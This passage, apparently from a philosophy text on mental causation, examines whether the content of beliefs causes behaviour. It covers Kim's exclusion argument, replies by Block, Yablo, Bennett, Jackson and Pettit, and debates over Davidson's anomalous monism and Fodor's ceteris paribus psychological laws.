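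In Schweizer's *The Elimination of Meaning in Computational Theories of Mind*, he allows that the brain may contain structures that mirror its surroundings, such as spatial maps. But he thinks these guide behaviour only through their causal and syntactic properties, and that there is no fact about what they are really about. Researchers may find it convenient to describe them as representations. For Schweizer this is a choice of description, and he appeals to Ockham's razor, the principle that one should not posit more than one needs, to keep content out of the theory itself. (John Searle reasons in the opposite direction: minds really do have meaningful thoughts, syntax cannot supply meaning, and so the mind is not just a computer program.)

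The case for leaving content out depends on what psychologists are trying to explain. If they want to know why one symbol follows another, or why a muscle contracts, a syntactic account may be enough. But Fodor wanted to explain why people who start from true beliefs tend to reach true conclusions. No one can state this fact without mentioning content, because only something with content can be true. Stich and Field could reply that a science of the mind need not explain it. Hilary Putnam once held a similar view, on which cognitive scientists would use syntactic models while people went on interpreting one another's thoughts and speech in everyday life.

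Tyler Burge objects that psychologists do not work in the way Stich and Field recommend. Those who study perception explain how the visual system gets from patterns of light on the retina to representations of shapes, sizes and colours in the surroundings. They identify perceptual states by what those states represent, and Burge argues that formal syntactic descriptions play no significant part in their theories. Neuroscientists describe the brain without mentioning content, but their descriptions of neurons are not syntactic, because very different physical systems are supposed to be able to share the same syntax. If Burge is right, Stich and Field are asking these psychologists to replace the descriptions they use with syntactic ones that nobody has yet supplied. His objection counts against dropping content from these theories now, but a critic could still say that content helps psychologists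 describe perceptual processes without helping to cause them.

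## Does the lower-level cause leave nothing for content to do?

The critic of content has so far assumed that the syntax of a thought has effects. But according to Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument, if mental properties are distinct from physical ones, only the physical properties have effects.

### One belief and one arm movement

Oscar believes that the glass on the shelf contains water, and his arm goes up to take it. Call the property of having this belief M, and call the neural property that realizes it in Oscar at that moment P. (For now, suppose that the content of the belief depends only on what is inside Oscar.) Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, argues from claims that many philosophers who think everything is physical accept. For this case they come to the following:

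1. M and P are distinct properties, because someone with a different brain could have the same belief without having P.
2. Mental properties depend on physical ones, so anyone who has P must have M. Philosophers call this supervenience.
3. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. This is the completeness, or causal closure, of the physical.
4. If an effect has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause and occurring at the same time is also a cause of it, unless the effect is overdetermined. This is the exclusion principle.
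5. Physical effects are not systematically overdetermined.

An effect is overdetermined when it has two separate causes, each of which would have been enough on its own. The usual example is the death of a victim shot by two assassins at the same moment, where either shot would have been fatal.

The rise of Oscar's arm is a physical effect, so by claim 3 it had a sufficient physical cause. The obvious candidate is his having P, together with whatever else his body needed, such as working nerves. By claim 1, having M is distinct from having P. Claim 4 then allows M to be a cause only if the movement was overdetermined, which claim 5 rules out. So Oscar's having that belief did not cause his arm to go up.

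The exclusion principle does not favour physical causes, so one might ask why we must reject M rather than P as the cause of the movement. Kim answers that if we rejected P and kept M, claim 3 would still require the movement to have a physical cause, and the same conflict would arise again.

Kim extends the argument to beliefs that seem to cause other beliefs. Suppose Oscar goes on to believe that he can have a drink. This second belief has its own neural realizer, which is enough to guarantee it whatever happened before. Kim argues that the first belief could therefore cause the second only by causing a physical state that guarantees it, just as one can relieve a headache only by changing something in the brain. But that state is a physical effect, so the argument applies again. Kim compares the two beliefs to successive shadows of a moving car.

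Claim 3 still allows for physical events with no cause, and even for souls, provided that souls are never needed to explain a physical event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the claim's defenders appeal to the record of physics and physiology, where researchers have explained many events without needing an irreducibly mental cause. Some philosophers reject the claim. Lynne Rudder Baker argued that we should give it up if it conflicts with our ordinary practice of explaining actions by beliefs. Others, following Bertrand Russell, doubt that physics describes causes at all. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, points out that the exclusion argument is incompatible with this doubt, since the argument requires physical states to have causal powers.

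Kim thought that only claim 1 was open to negotiation, and that anyone who wants beliefs to have effects should be prepared to reduce them to physical states. He was optimistic about reducing beliefs, so he did not conclude that they have no effects. He was not optimistic about reducing the felt qualities of experience.

### Syntax has many realizers too

The inference device's symbol "P" would have the same syntax whether it was printed in ink, punched in card or stored as a voltage. If there are mental words, different neural states could presumably count as the same word, in two people or in one person at different times. Let S be the property of having a belief with a certain syntax. S is distinct from the neural property P, because other neural properties could realize S. On the common assumption that syntax depends only on what is inside the thinker, P guarantees S. P is still sufficient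 for the arm movement, so by the same steps as before, S did not cause Oscar's arm to go up.

This makes it hard to combine Kim's exclusion argument with the screening-off argument against content, whose first premise was that each step of mental processing happens in virtue of syntax. If Kim's argument is sound, that premise is false. Kim's argument may instead be unsound because a higher-level property can be causally relevant even when its realizer is sufficient for the effect. In that case, the fact that syntax is sufficient for the next step of a person's thinking does not show that content is irrelevant, and the critic also has to rely on the claim that content can vary while syntax stays the same.

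Kim's argument does not support the purely syntactic models of the mind that Stich and Field recommended, either. On his argument, a syntactic psychology would cite causally idle properties just as often as a psychology of beliefs and desires. The exclusion principle does not exempt syntax, even if syntax is closer to physics than content is.

### Do causal powers drain away?

Kim's argument also applies to other sciences, since being a heart or an earthquake is a higher-level property too. It applies even to the neural property P, because neural properties depend on the chemistry of neurons, which depends on the physics of atoms. If the properties at each level are distinct from those below, the argument seems to leave causal powers only to the properties that fundamental physics describes.

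Philosophers have drawn opposite lessons from this. Fodor and Baker found it reassuring because nobody seriously doubts that hearts pump blood, so an argument that would make being a heart irrelevant must be flawed. Louise Antony replied that it is open to question whether properties like being a heart have effects. Kim thought the real issue was *how* mental properties could have effects, and learning that biologists have the same problem does not help explain that.

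Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, makes a stronger objection. Physicists do not know whether matter has a bottom level. The particles that the Standard Model treats as elementary may have parts, and those parts may have parts, without end. If so, and if the properties at every level depend on those of a lower one, then by the reasoning he objects to, each level loses its causal powers to the level beneath and nothing causes anything.

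Block imagines a lawyer for a tobacco company who argues that it is an open question whether there is a bottom level, so it is an open question whether cancer ever causes death, so the company need not pay damages. We should reject the lawyer's argument, and Block thinks we should reject the exclusion principle along with it. The reasoning can be set out in two lines:

If there is no bottom level, there is no causation.

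There is causation.

If there is no bottom level, the exclusion argument implies that cancer has never killed anyone. Cancer obviously does kill people, so it follows that there is a bottom level. But nobody can settle a question in particle physics this way, so the first premise, which comes from the exclusion argument, must be at fault. Block distinguishes this from ordinary scepticism. If the world had begun five seconds ago, it would also follow that cancer has never killed anyone, but physicists regard the existence of a bottom level as an open question and do not regard the five-second hypothesis as one.

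Kim gave two arguments against the claim that causal powers drain away to lower levels. The first is that Oscar's beliefs and his neural properties are all properties of Oscar, so powers do not pass from large objects to small ones. As Block replies, this only changes what we call a level. Oscar also has biochemical and atomic properties, and powers could drain from his mental properties to those.

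Kim's better answer was that many higher-level properties are identical to arrangements of lower-level ones. Being water just is being made of H₂O, so the two cannot compete as causes. Block objects that many properties are shared by things with different compositions. Diamond is a crystal and glass is not, yet both are rigid, and rigid things of either kind obey the same law about angular momentum, which helps explain why a bicycle turns when its rider leans. Kim usually responded to such cases by splitting the property in two, which here would give diamond rigidity and glass rigidity. Since a single law covers both, it is hard to see a reason for the split other than saving the exclusion principle.

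The argument's generality does not refute it. Someone could accept that only fundamental physical properties produce effects, and that we call hearts and earthquakes causes only for convenience. But content would then be idle only in the way rigidity is, which is much less alarming than being idle in the way the meaning of the soprano's plea was. Block's argument about the bottom level does count against the exclusion principle itself, unless Kim can supply identities at every lower level. It does not explain how a belief and its realizer can both matter, and the replies below are attempts to do so.

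### Identity and shared powers

If M is identical to P, then P cannot exclude M as a cause. But people with different brains can share a belief, which makes it hard to identify the belief with a single physical property. Kim proposed defining a belief by its causal role and then looking for whatever plays that role in a particular population, person or even moment. If P plays that role in Oscar now, his having the belief now would be nothing over and above his having P now, so it would have all of P's effects.

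Block thinks this confuses two properties. If the sky had been green, lawns would have matched the sky, but they would not have been blue. So matching the sky is a different property from being blue, even though blue things in fact match it. Likewise, having some state that plays the role of a belief is a different property from P, the property that plays that role in Oscar. Block suggests that Kim's claim is best understood as a claim about words, on which "the belief" refers to whichever physical property plays the role in the case at hand. Oscar's belief then has effects, but there is no longer a single property that he shares with everyone else who thinks the glass contains water. This is a serious problem for psychologists, who want to generalize about such people.

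Other philosophers identify instances of properties instead. A trope is a particular instance of a property, such as this paperweight's squareness as opposed to squareness in general. John Heil and David Robb hold that Oscar has the belief and has P in virtue of the same trope. It belongs to two types, one mental and one physical, and people with different brains can have tropes of the same mental type. Critics ask whether the trope moves the arm because it is mental or because it is physical, which was the original question. A defender can answer that a trope is already the respect in which something acts, so there is no further respect to ask about. That may be right, but it doesn't show why the mental type is worth citing when we explain the movement.

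The subset view, which Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson developed, keeps M and P distinct. Properties give their bearers causal powers, and on this view the powers that come with M are some of the powers that come with each of its realizers:

powers of M ⊂ powers of P.

P might also give Oscar the power to produce a particular pattern on a brain scan, which another realizer of the same belief would not. If someone steps on your toe, both the person and the foot hurt you, and neither makes the other redundant. In the same way, P's power to raise the arm includes M's, and M does not have to add a further power to be a cause.

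The subset view's weak point is its assumption that M has the power to raise arms. The green paperweight has the power to dent clay because of its weight, not its colour. Anyone who suspects that a belief's content is like the colour will say that P has the power to raise the arm and M does not. The subset view explains how M could have effects without competing with P, but it gives this sceptic no reason to agree that M has them.

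### The pigeon, the scarlet patch and the right amount of detail

In 1992, Stephen Yablo described a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things of any shade and at nothing else. It pecks when shown a scarlet patch. The patch's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, but nobody would infer that its being red was irrelevant. Philosophers call red a determinable and scarlet one of its determinates, because to be scarlet is to be red in a specific way. Yablo proposed that a mental property is related to its realizer as red is to scarlet. His later paper *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* adds that the weaker state is in a sense part of the stronger one, as Socrates' drinking the hemlock is part of his guzzling it, and that wholes do not pre-empt their parts.

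Yablo also argues that red is the better candidate for the cause. He puts screening off in terms of what would have happened, not probabilities: *x* screens off *y* from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had *x* occurred without *y*. A cause should then be proportional to its effect:

*c* causes *e* only if (i) no part of *c* screens *c* off from *e*, and (ii) *c* screens off from *e* anything that *c* is part of.

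Being scarlet fails condition (i) because the pigeon would still have pecked if the patch had been red but not scarlet, so redness screens scarlet off. Being coloured fails condition (ii) because the pigeon would not have pecked at a coloured patch that was not red. Being red meets both conditions. Similarly, if Oscar's arm would still have gone up had some other neural property realized his belief, then M is to P as red is to scarlet, and M is the more proportional cause.

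Several philosophers deny that beliefs are related to neural states as determinables are to their determinates. According to *Crimson brain, red mind*, determinates of the same determinable must be incompatible, as scarlet and crimson are, but realizers of the same mental property need not be. *Determination and mental causation* concludes that, on two common accounts of the mind, mental and physical properties don't meet the requirements for determination. These objections damage the analogy more than the idea of proportionality, which only requires that M be less specific than P in some sense.

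A more serious difficulty is that the principle may rule out too many causes. If scarlet fails the test, then so does P, and Oscar's neural state did not cause his arm to go up. That would be exclusion from above, which conflicts with the completeness of the physical. *Contrastive mental causation* raises this problem and answers it by making causation relative to contrasts. The patch's being scarlet rather than blue can then cause the pecking, although its being scarlet rather than crimson does not. Kistler avoids the problem by allowing that both "red caused the pecking" and "scarlet caused the pecking" are true, and treating the first as the better explanation. This view needs a further argument that two causal claims about the same movement can both be true, since Kim denies that.

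### Ensuring an effect without producing it

Jackson and Pettit agree with Kim that P produces the movement, but they say that M programs for it, meaning that any state that realized M would have produced such a movement too. They compare M to a computer program, which ensures that some electronic process will bring about a result but is not itself one of those processes. *Program Explanation* (2024), a reprint of their 1990 essay, describes the mistake as assuming that a property can be causally relevant only by being causally efficacious.

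The condition for programming is too easy to meet. Every green load of over 20 kilograms would bring the shelf down, so the property of being such a load programs for the collapse, though the colour has nothing to do with it. Pettit describes a stricter notion, on which a property makes a difference to an effect if its presence programs for the effect and its absence programs for the effect's absence. Being a green load of over 20 kilograms makes no difference in this sense, because a red load of 23 kilograms would also bring the shelf down. Pettit nevertheless regards programming alone as the simpler answer to Kim. It is simpler, but we need the stricter notion to tell whether a belief's content is relevant to what the belief causes, as the load's weight is, or irrelevant, as its colour is.

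### Two causes without a coincidence

One can also accept that M and P are both sufficient causes and deny that this is objectionable. Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, explores rejecting the exclusion principle along these lines, following Karen Bennett among others. Bennett's test for overdetermination uses two conditionals, which for Oscar are:

(a) If M had occurred without P, his arm would still have gone up.

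(b) If P had occurred without M, his arm would still have gone up.

When two assassins shoot the same victim, both conditionals are true and both describe possible situations, since either assassin could have stayed at home. But if P guarantees M, then (b) describes an impossible situation, P without M. It is at best trivially true, so it gives no sign of a second, independent cause. Overdetermination seemed absurd because it suggested that two separate processes happen to converge every time anyone acts. Here there is no such coincidence, because P guarantees M.

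Kim objected to conditional (a) on the grounds that if M could move the arm without P, a physical event would then have no physical cause. Block replied with the example of Cain strangling Abel. Had the brothers eaten different portions of the same kinds of food for ten years, their bodies would have consisted of different molecules, and Cain would still have strangled Abel. The death would still have had a physical cause, but one involving different molecules. Similarly, if Oscar had held his belief without P, some other neural property would presumably have realized it and moved his arm.

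Bennett's test removes one reason for thinking that M cannot be a cause, but it does not show that M is one. P also guarantees the property of having P or living on the moon, which causes nothing, just like Jagbir's property of smiling or climbing Everest.

Much depends on what causation is. Corry (2013), in *Emerging from the Causal Drain*, notes that some notions of causation survive Kim's argument. If causes are what effects depend on, an effect can depend on both a property and its realizer. Kim had a stronger notion in mind, which he called generation or production, and he thought human agency requires it. That notion naturally suggests a fixed amount of work that only one cause can do, a picture Block finds misleading. He argues that if causes are sufficient because laws connect them with their effects, and there are such laws at several levels, we cannot add up the work done at each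 level. Kim's argument is strongest for people who share his conception of production, but few everyday or scientific claims about causes clearly require it.

### Content that no brain state guarantees

Twin Oscar also has P, and his arm also goes up, but he believes that his glass contains XYZ. If content is wide, then P does not guarantee M. Only P together with Oscar's surroundings or history does. This undermines most of the replies to Kim:

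- M cannot be identical to P, because Twin Oscar has P without M. An instance of P could still count as a belief about water because of the rivers and taps around Oscar, but then it is even less clear that it moves his arm *as* a belief about water.
- The subset view fails if a property is nothing more than the powers it gives. Twin Oscar's neural state gives him every power that Oscar's does, so he too would believe that his glass contains water.
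- Bennett's conditional (b) now describes a possible situation, namely Twin Oscar's, and it is true there. P can occur without M and still raise the arm.

A wide property can still program for a movement. Believing that the glass contains water does so if every state that amounted to that belief would have made Oscar's arm rise. But the property fails Pettit's stricter test, because Twin Oscar lacks it and moves in the same way.

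Yablo thinks proportionality carries over as well. He distinguishes thick wide beliefs, which include an inner state such as a narrow content or a piece of syntax as a part, from thin ones, which do not. Proportionality counts against thick beliefs, since the inner part would have moved the arm by itself. But it only rules out causes that are screened off by their own parts, and a thin belief has no such inner part. To rule out thin beliefs, a critic would have to require that no other candidate, whether or not it is part of the cause, screens off the cause, and that the cause screens off every other candidate. Yablo calls this superproportionality and argues that hardly anything would satisfy it.

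He supports this with a calculation. Suppose there are *n* candidates, and for any two it is an even chance whether each screens off the other. A candidate survives a given rival with probability 1/4, because it has to screen the rival off and not be screened off in return. No two candidates can both survive, so the probability that none does is

1 − *n*(1/4)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is 50% for two candidates, 81% for three and 98% for five. (Yablo's own figures are slightly higher for small *n*, because he treats the eliminations as independent.) The even chances are made up, so the percentages mean little, but they illustrate how demanding the stronger condition is.

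Yablo also gives a reason why a wide belief might be the better cause. He says he gets anxious whenever he believes he is in Paris. He could think of himself as being there in so many ways that no description of his inner states would capture them all, and they are united by being about Paris. This is a good reason to group the states by their wide content, but less clearly a reason to think the content contributes to the anxiety, since a duplicate of Yablo in a duplicate of Paris would be just as anxious. Proportionality is also only a necessary condition on causes, so a thin belief could meet it without being a cause.

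Syntax is in a better position than wide content here because P guarantees S. If the subset view and Bennett's reply work at all, both are available for syntax. A philosopher could therefore use either to defend syntax against Kim's argument and still hold that wide content has no causal effects.

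## Do laws about beliefs and desires make content causally responsible?

One reply to Kim was that a cause is sufficient for its effect because a law connects the two, and that laws exist at several levels. If some of those laws connect what people believe and want with what they do, content may have effects even though physical causes are also sufficient. Davidson denied that there are strict laws of this kind, and his critics concluded that, on his view, content has no effects.

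### Davidson's anomalous monism

Davidson's paper *Mental Events* (1970) combines three claims, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out roughly as follows:

1. Some mental events cause physical events or are their effects.
2. Whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers the two events.
3. There are no strict laws by which we could predict or explain mental events.

A strict law has no exceptions, though it may give only probabilities. Suppose Oscar's desire for water makes his legs move. By claim 2, a strict law covers the desire and the movement. By claim 3, that law cannot describe the desire as a desire. Davidson concluded that the desire must also be a physical event, and that the strict law covers it under a physical description. He called this view anomalous monism, "monism" because mental events are physical events and "anomalous" because no strict laws govern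 them as mental.

Davidson based the third claim on how we find out what people think. If Oscar says he wants water and then walks away from the sink, we look for an interpretation that makes his behavior reasonable, such as that he thinks the tap is broken. Physicists don't have to interpret electrons as reasonable in order to describe them. Davidson thought that, because of this difference, mental descriptions don't match physical ones closely enough for strict laws to connect them.

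Davidson's critics replied that if every cause has its effects under a strict law, and strict laws concern only physical properties, then only the physical properties of Oscar's desire helped to move his legs. LePore and Loewer defended Davidson by considering what would have happened if the event had not been that desire. Fodor instead rejected the assumption that only strict laws can make a property causally responsible.

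### Fodor's test for causal responsibility

In *Making Mind Matter More* (1989), Fodor used the word "epiphobia" for the fear of turning into an epiphenomenalist. He thought that people had this fear because they misunderstood what makes a property causally responsible for something. His own account comes to this:

A property *F* of a cause is responsible for a property *G* of its effect if, by a causal law, an event's being *F* is sufficient for an event that is *G* to occur.

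The law need not belong to physics. Fodor (1974) had already attacked the idea that the special sciences, meaning all sciences other than fundamental physics, must reduce to physics. He said this would mean that "the more the special sciences succeed, the more they ought to disappear". The law may also be a ceteris paribus law, one that holds other things being equal. In a lecture in the Gifford Archives, Putnam illustrates Fodor's usage with the geologists' claim that, other things being equal, rocks of one stratum always lie below rocks of another. Fodor would call this a law, even though an earthquake could turn the rocks over.

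Suppose a sailor lives on biscuit and salt beef for months and gets scurvy. It is a law, other things being equal, that people who lack vitamin C get scurvy, so by this test the diet's lack of vitamin C was responsible for the disease. The diet was also brown, but no law connects brown diets with scurvy, so its colour was not responsible. The test also gives sensible results for the soprano and the paperweight, since no law connects the meaning of a plea with broken glass or the colour of a paperweight with dents in clay.

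For actions, the law that philosophers usually discuss is something like this:

Other things being equal, if a person wants *x*, believes they can get *x* by doing *y*, and judges that doing *y* is best, all things considered, they form an intention to do *y* and do *y* because of that intention.

If Oscar wants water, believes that he can get it by going to the sink, and thinks that this is the best thing to do, then, other things being equal, he goes to the sink. The general law is that anyone who wants *x*, believes that they can get *x* by doing *y*, and thinks that *y* is the best thing to do will, other things being equal, do *y*. The law does not mention water, but it requires the desire and the belief to be about the same *x*, and the belief and the action to involve the same *y*. If Oscar had wanted juice and believed that he could get it by going to the refrigerator, the same law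 would have connected his thoughts with walking to the refrigerator.

This law has exceptions, since Oscar might have a stroke before he reaches the sink. So his beliefs and desires cannot be sufficient for the walk whatever else happens. Write A for his having those beliefs and desires, B for his going to the sink, and C for whatever has to be in place for the law to apply, such as working nerves. Then Fodor's claim is that

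if C holds, A is sufficient for B.

Fodor thought it unreasonable to want more than this. Striking a match lights it only if the match is dry and oxygen is present, but nobody infers that striking matches is irrelevant to lighting them.

Davidson later appealed to laws with exceptions. Fodor doubted that Davidson was entitled to them, and Antony and Kim developed the doubt. If Davidson's view leaves the effects of mental properties as open as Antony argued, there is no regularity that could have exceptions. Fodor didn't face this problem, since he thought that psychology had laws, but he had to show that a generalization with so many exceptions could be a law.

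### Is "other things being equal" an empty phrase?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) describes a dilemma for such laws. Without the phrase "other things being equal", the belief-desire law is false, because people do not always do what they judge best. Adding the phrase may reduce the law to the claim that people do what they judge best unless they don't, which is true but uninformative. One could try to list the exceptions, but Strevens (2012) reports in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges* that some writers think a complete list for such a law might have to be infinitely long.

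Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* that psychologists usually cannot explain the exceptions in psychological terms, but scientists working at a lower level can. A neurologist, for example, can explain why a stroke stopped Oscar from walking. The phrase "other things being equal" would then stand for real conditions, even though psychologists have no words for them.

In 1991 the journal *Mind* published an exchange between Fodor and the philosopher Stephen Schiffer about whether this works. Schiffer (1991), in *Ceteris paribus laws*, denied that there are any true psychological laws. Fischer Servi (2005), in *On the Schiffer-Fodor Controversy over Ceteris Paribus Psychological Laws*, reconstructs the argument. Schiffer began with a definition that Fodor might accept:

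"Other things being equal, A leads to B" is true if and only if, for every physical realizer R of A, there is a condition C such that R and C together are sufficient for B.

Condition C is called a completer. Schiffer objected that some realizers may have no completer. Suppose that in one unusual brain, the state that realizes a desire for water can never start a walk, whatever else is going on there. Then the definition makes the law false, however well it works in all other brains.

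Fodor answered that a brain state does not realize a desire for water unless it behaves like one in most respects. The state in the unusual brain might still lead its owner to ask for water, look for it and enjoy drinking it. So Fodor loosened the definition. For every realizer R of A, either

(a) R has a completer for this law, or

(b) R has completers for many of the laws about A.

Several critics noticed that the new definition makes too many statements true. For example, on this definition it is true that, other things being equal, people who want water recite the alphabet backwards. Every genuine realizer of the desire for water satisfies (b), because satisfying (b) is what makes it genuine. Any other statement about what people who want water do comes out true for the same reason. One of these critics, Arnold Silverberg, suggested adding that a realizer may lack a completer for a law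 only if enough other realizers have one.

Fischer Servi thinks the critics misread Fodor. On this reading, Fodor was saying what makes a law true, and he took for granted a network of laws that never included statements about reciting the alphabet. The reading is fair, but it creates some difficulty for Fodor's test for causal responsibility. To apply the test to content, we have to know which generalizations about content are laws, and on this reading the definition presupposes that knowledge.

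Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a different account, on which a ceteris paribus law has real substance if every exception to it has an independent explanation. Earman and Roberts (2013), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, argue that no such account succeeds. Fischer Servi reports their counterexample, the statement that, other things being equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity. A wooden ball is an exception, but its molecular structure explains why it does not conduct, as it does for every other sphere that does not conduct. If the statement were a law, Fodor's test would make a copper ball's roundness responsible for its conductivity.

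Others think the phrase is harmless. Lange (2013), in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, denies that its meaning is indeterminate and argues that a law need not correspond to a regularity in any straightforward way. *Ceteris Paribus Laws, Component Forces* (2008) argues that each ceteris paribus law holds as firmly as other laws do, and that exceptions arise because the further law about how several influences combine sometimes fails. If Oscar wants water but is afraid of the dog in the kitchen, his desire and his fear might each have their usual influence even if there is no reliable rule about what he will do.

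Schiffer did not think people should stop explaining one another's actions by beliefs and desires. He thought everyday generalizations about beliefs and desires express what we expect, while those of cognitive scientists describe how a mechanism works, much as one might describe what a program does. According to Schiffer, such descriptions are useful but neither true nor false. Fischer Servi asks whether it is at least true that a given brain runs a given program. If it is, a statement of what such brains do when nothing goes wrong looks very much like a ceteris paribus law.

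Fischer Servi concludes that neither Schiffer nor Fodor has been refuted. Fodor also needed these laws for his theory of how symbols get their content, as *Ceteris Paribus Laws and Psychological Explanations* (2022) points out. The lack of an agreed definition is a weak reason to reject all such laws. Nobody has a complete list of the exceptions to the law about vitamin C and scurvy, but that is no reason to doubt it. The example about spheres is more worrying for Fodor, because it shows that a generalization can have explicable exceptions even when the property it cites isn't relevant to anything.

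### Laws about content and mechanisms that use syntax

Fodor held both that the belief-desire law is a genuine law and that mental processes respond only to the form of symbols. In 1983 Stich asked how syntax alone can determine what happens to thoughts if they fall under psychological laws because of their content. Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, calls this "Stich's puzzle".

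Fodor answered that Stich had confused laws with the mechanisms that implement them. He compared psychological laws to the generalization that tall parents tend to have tall children, which geneticists can explain in terms of genes without mentioning anyone's height. Similarly, a psychological law can be about content while the mechanism that implements it is computational. Fodor added that different people's brains might implement the same law with different computations. Two people who want water could both go to a sink because of symbols that differ in form. A purely syntactic psychology would then need a separate generalization for each kind of brain, and would miss what these people have in common.

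Devitt objects that if saying a theory operates at a different level were enough to rescue it, one could rescue any discredited folk theory. He thinks a defender must show that the higher-level theory explains something the lower-level one does not, and that the lower-level properties realize or implement the higher-level ones. He argues that Fodor's account fails on both counts.

The second requirement is especially hard to meet if content is wide. Certain genes, together with enough food, make a person tall, but the syntax of Oscar's thought does not make it a thought about H₂O, since his twin's thought has the same syntax but is not about H₂O. If computation is to implement laws about wide content, something has to keep syntax and wide content correlated.

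### *The Elm and the Expert*

Fodor took up this problem in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994). He had by then given up narrow content, and held that a symbol's content consists in causal or lawlike relations between the symbol and things in the world. Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, set out the argument that he had to answer:

1. If computation implements laws about content, then some computational property must be sufficient for having a given content.
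2. Content is a relation to things outside the thinker.
3. No computational property is sufficient for such a relation, since computational properties are internal.

Fodor rejected premise 1, comparing its demand to expecting that having ears should guarantee having siblings. Computational properties only have to go with content reliably in this world and in others with the same laws, rather than guarantee it in every possible world. Exceptions are allowed if they are rare and unsystematic.

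Fodor drew an analogy with money. Something can look like a dollar bill without being one, but the police arrest counterfeiters, so people who go by looks are almost always right. Fodor then had to show that syntax is an equally good guide to content, and he considered several ways in which the two might fail to match.

One problem is that two symbols with the same content might affect behaviour differently. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta and did not want to marry his mother, but Jocasta was his mother. On Fodor's theory, his mental words for Jocasta and for his mother had the same content, yet they affected his behaviour very differently. Fodor replied that such cases must be rare, because people generally know the facts that the success of their actions depends on. If they didn't, he argued, practical reasoning would be useless.

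The opposite possibility is that symbols with the same syntax might have different contents, as in Oscar and his twin. Fodor's answer was that there is no Twin Earth, and that nothing like it would exist in any world with laws close to ours. (The title of the book refers to a less exotic case. Fodor could not tell an elm from a beech, though an expert could, so his thoughts about the two trees might differ in content without any suitable difference in their computational roles.)

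Brook and Stainton find odd gaps in Fodor's project, though they do not claim that it fails. Fodor promises a mechanism that does for content what the police do for money, but for Oedipus and Twin Earth he instead explains why the bad cases are too rare to need one. Brook and Stainton suggest that natural selection, which Fodor was reluctant to appeal to, may keep people so well informed about which of their symbols refer to the same thing, if anything does.

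Brook and Stainton's more serious objection uses an example from W. V. Quine. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, such as an ear still on its head. A symbol that reliably goes with rabbits therefore also reliably goes with undetached rabbit parts, so Fodor's theory does not determine which of them it means. Fodor proposed to settle this by looking at what the thinker infers. Nothing is both a rabbit and the front half of a rabbit, but an ear is part of both. So if someone is willing to apply "rabbit" and "front half of a rabbit" to the same thing, they are probably talking about parts. Brook and Stainton answer that a willingness to combine symbols is itself syntactic, and that Fodor gives no reason to expect it to correspond to the difference in meaning. They think he could do better by looking at the details of how rabbits and their parts cause people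 to use the symbol.

They also argue that Fodor's answers depend on which relation to the world gives a symbol its content. If the relation is the symbol's actual causal history, both of Oedipus's words are about Jocasta because both histories lead back to her. But Fodor preferred a view on which content depends on what would cause someone to use the symbol. On that view, Oscar and his twin mean the same thing by "water", because either of them would apply it to H₂O or XYZ. This removes the Twin Earth problem but creates one about Oedipus, who was disposed to use one word for Jocasta in some situations and the other word in others. Fodor needs to explain what makes these two dispositions amount to a single content.

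If Fodor can fill these gaps, he will have explained how there can be reliable laws about content in a mind that works by syntax. The money analogy shows that he would still have to explain how content itself could be causally responsible for what the mind does. A vending machine that checks only the size and printing of a bill reliably accepts genuine bills, because few people carry forgeries. But it does not accept a bill in virtue of the bill's being genuine, and it would accept a perfect forgery just as readily.

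### Does content only ride on its mechanism?

Critics object that the belief-desire law may be true only because each belief and desire has a realizer with the right effects, in which case content would have no effects of its own. This is Kim's worry applied to laws. If the laws of physics are complete in the sense that Loewer (2019) describes in *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, they already determine whether Oscar's legs move, or how likely they are to move, and it is hard to see what a psychological law could add.

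Fodor himself asked what the mechanism was. His distinction between laws and mechanisms suggests a reply: nearly every law outside fundamental physics depends on mechanisms that scientists describe in other terms. Biochemists can explain how a lack of vitamin C damages the body without mentioning diet, but we still say that a sailor's diet was responsible for his scurvy. If having a mechanism does not make diet irrelevant, it does not make content irrelevant either.

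This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a property with an underlying mechanism can never be causally responsible for anything. But it does not show that every property in a reliable law is responsible for what follows. Fodor's own example of tall parents is a counterexample, because their height does not make their children tall. Parents pass on the genes that made them tall, and those genes make their children tall. If doctors had used hormones to make two short children grow taller, those children would not later have had taller children as a result. The parents' height is like the barometer's falling needle. Sailors' diets, by contrast, are causally responsible for scurvy, because adding lemon juice prevents it.

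Fodor could say that his test requires a causal law, and that the law about tall parents is not one. But then we need a way of telling whether the belief-desire law is causal. It seems more like the law about scurvy, since we could stop Oscar from going to the sink by convincing him that the tap was broken. However, convincing him would change the syntax of his beliefs as well as their content, so a critic can still say that the change in syntax, not the change in content, kept him in his chair.

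## If the content had been different, would the behaviour have been different?

Convincing Oscar that the tap is broken changes the syntax of his beliefs along with their content, so it does not show which of the two kept him in his chair. To find out, we have to ask what he would have done if one of them had been different. This requires deciding what else to keep the same, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

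### LePore and Loewer's four conditions

In 1987 LePore and Loewer defended Davidson by asking what would have happened without the mental property. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their account, one event *a*'s being F brings about another event *b*'s being G when

1. *b* is an effect of *a*;
2. *a* has the property F, and *b* has the property G;
3. *b* would have lacked G if *a* had lacked F;
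4. neither *a*'s having F nor *b*'s having G requires the other as a matter of logic or metaphysics.

Let *a* be the event in Gus's brain that made him flip the light switch, and *b* the movement of his finger. Let F be the property of being a decision to turn on the light, and G that of being a switch-flipping. Then *a* caused *b*, *a* had F, and *b* had G. If *a* had not been a decision to turn on the light, because Gus had decided to sit in the dark, *b* would not have been a switch-flipping. Condition 4 excludes properties that meet the other conditions trivially, such as "causing a switch-flipping". Being a decision to turn on the light satisfies condition 4, since someone can make that decision and then fall before reaching the switch.

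LePore and Loewer thought this was compatible with Davidson's denial of strict psychological laws. The law about striking matches has exceptions too, but once a match has lit, we can confidently say it would not have lit if nobody had struck it.

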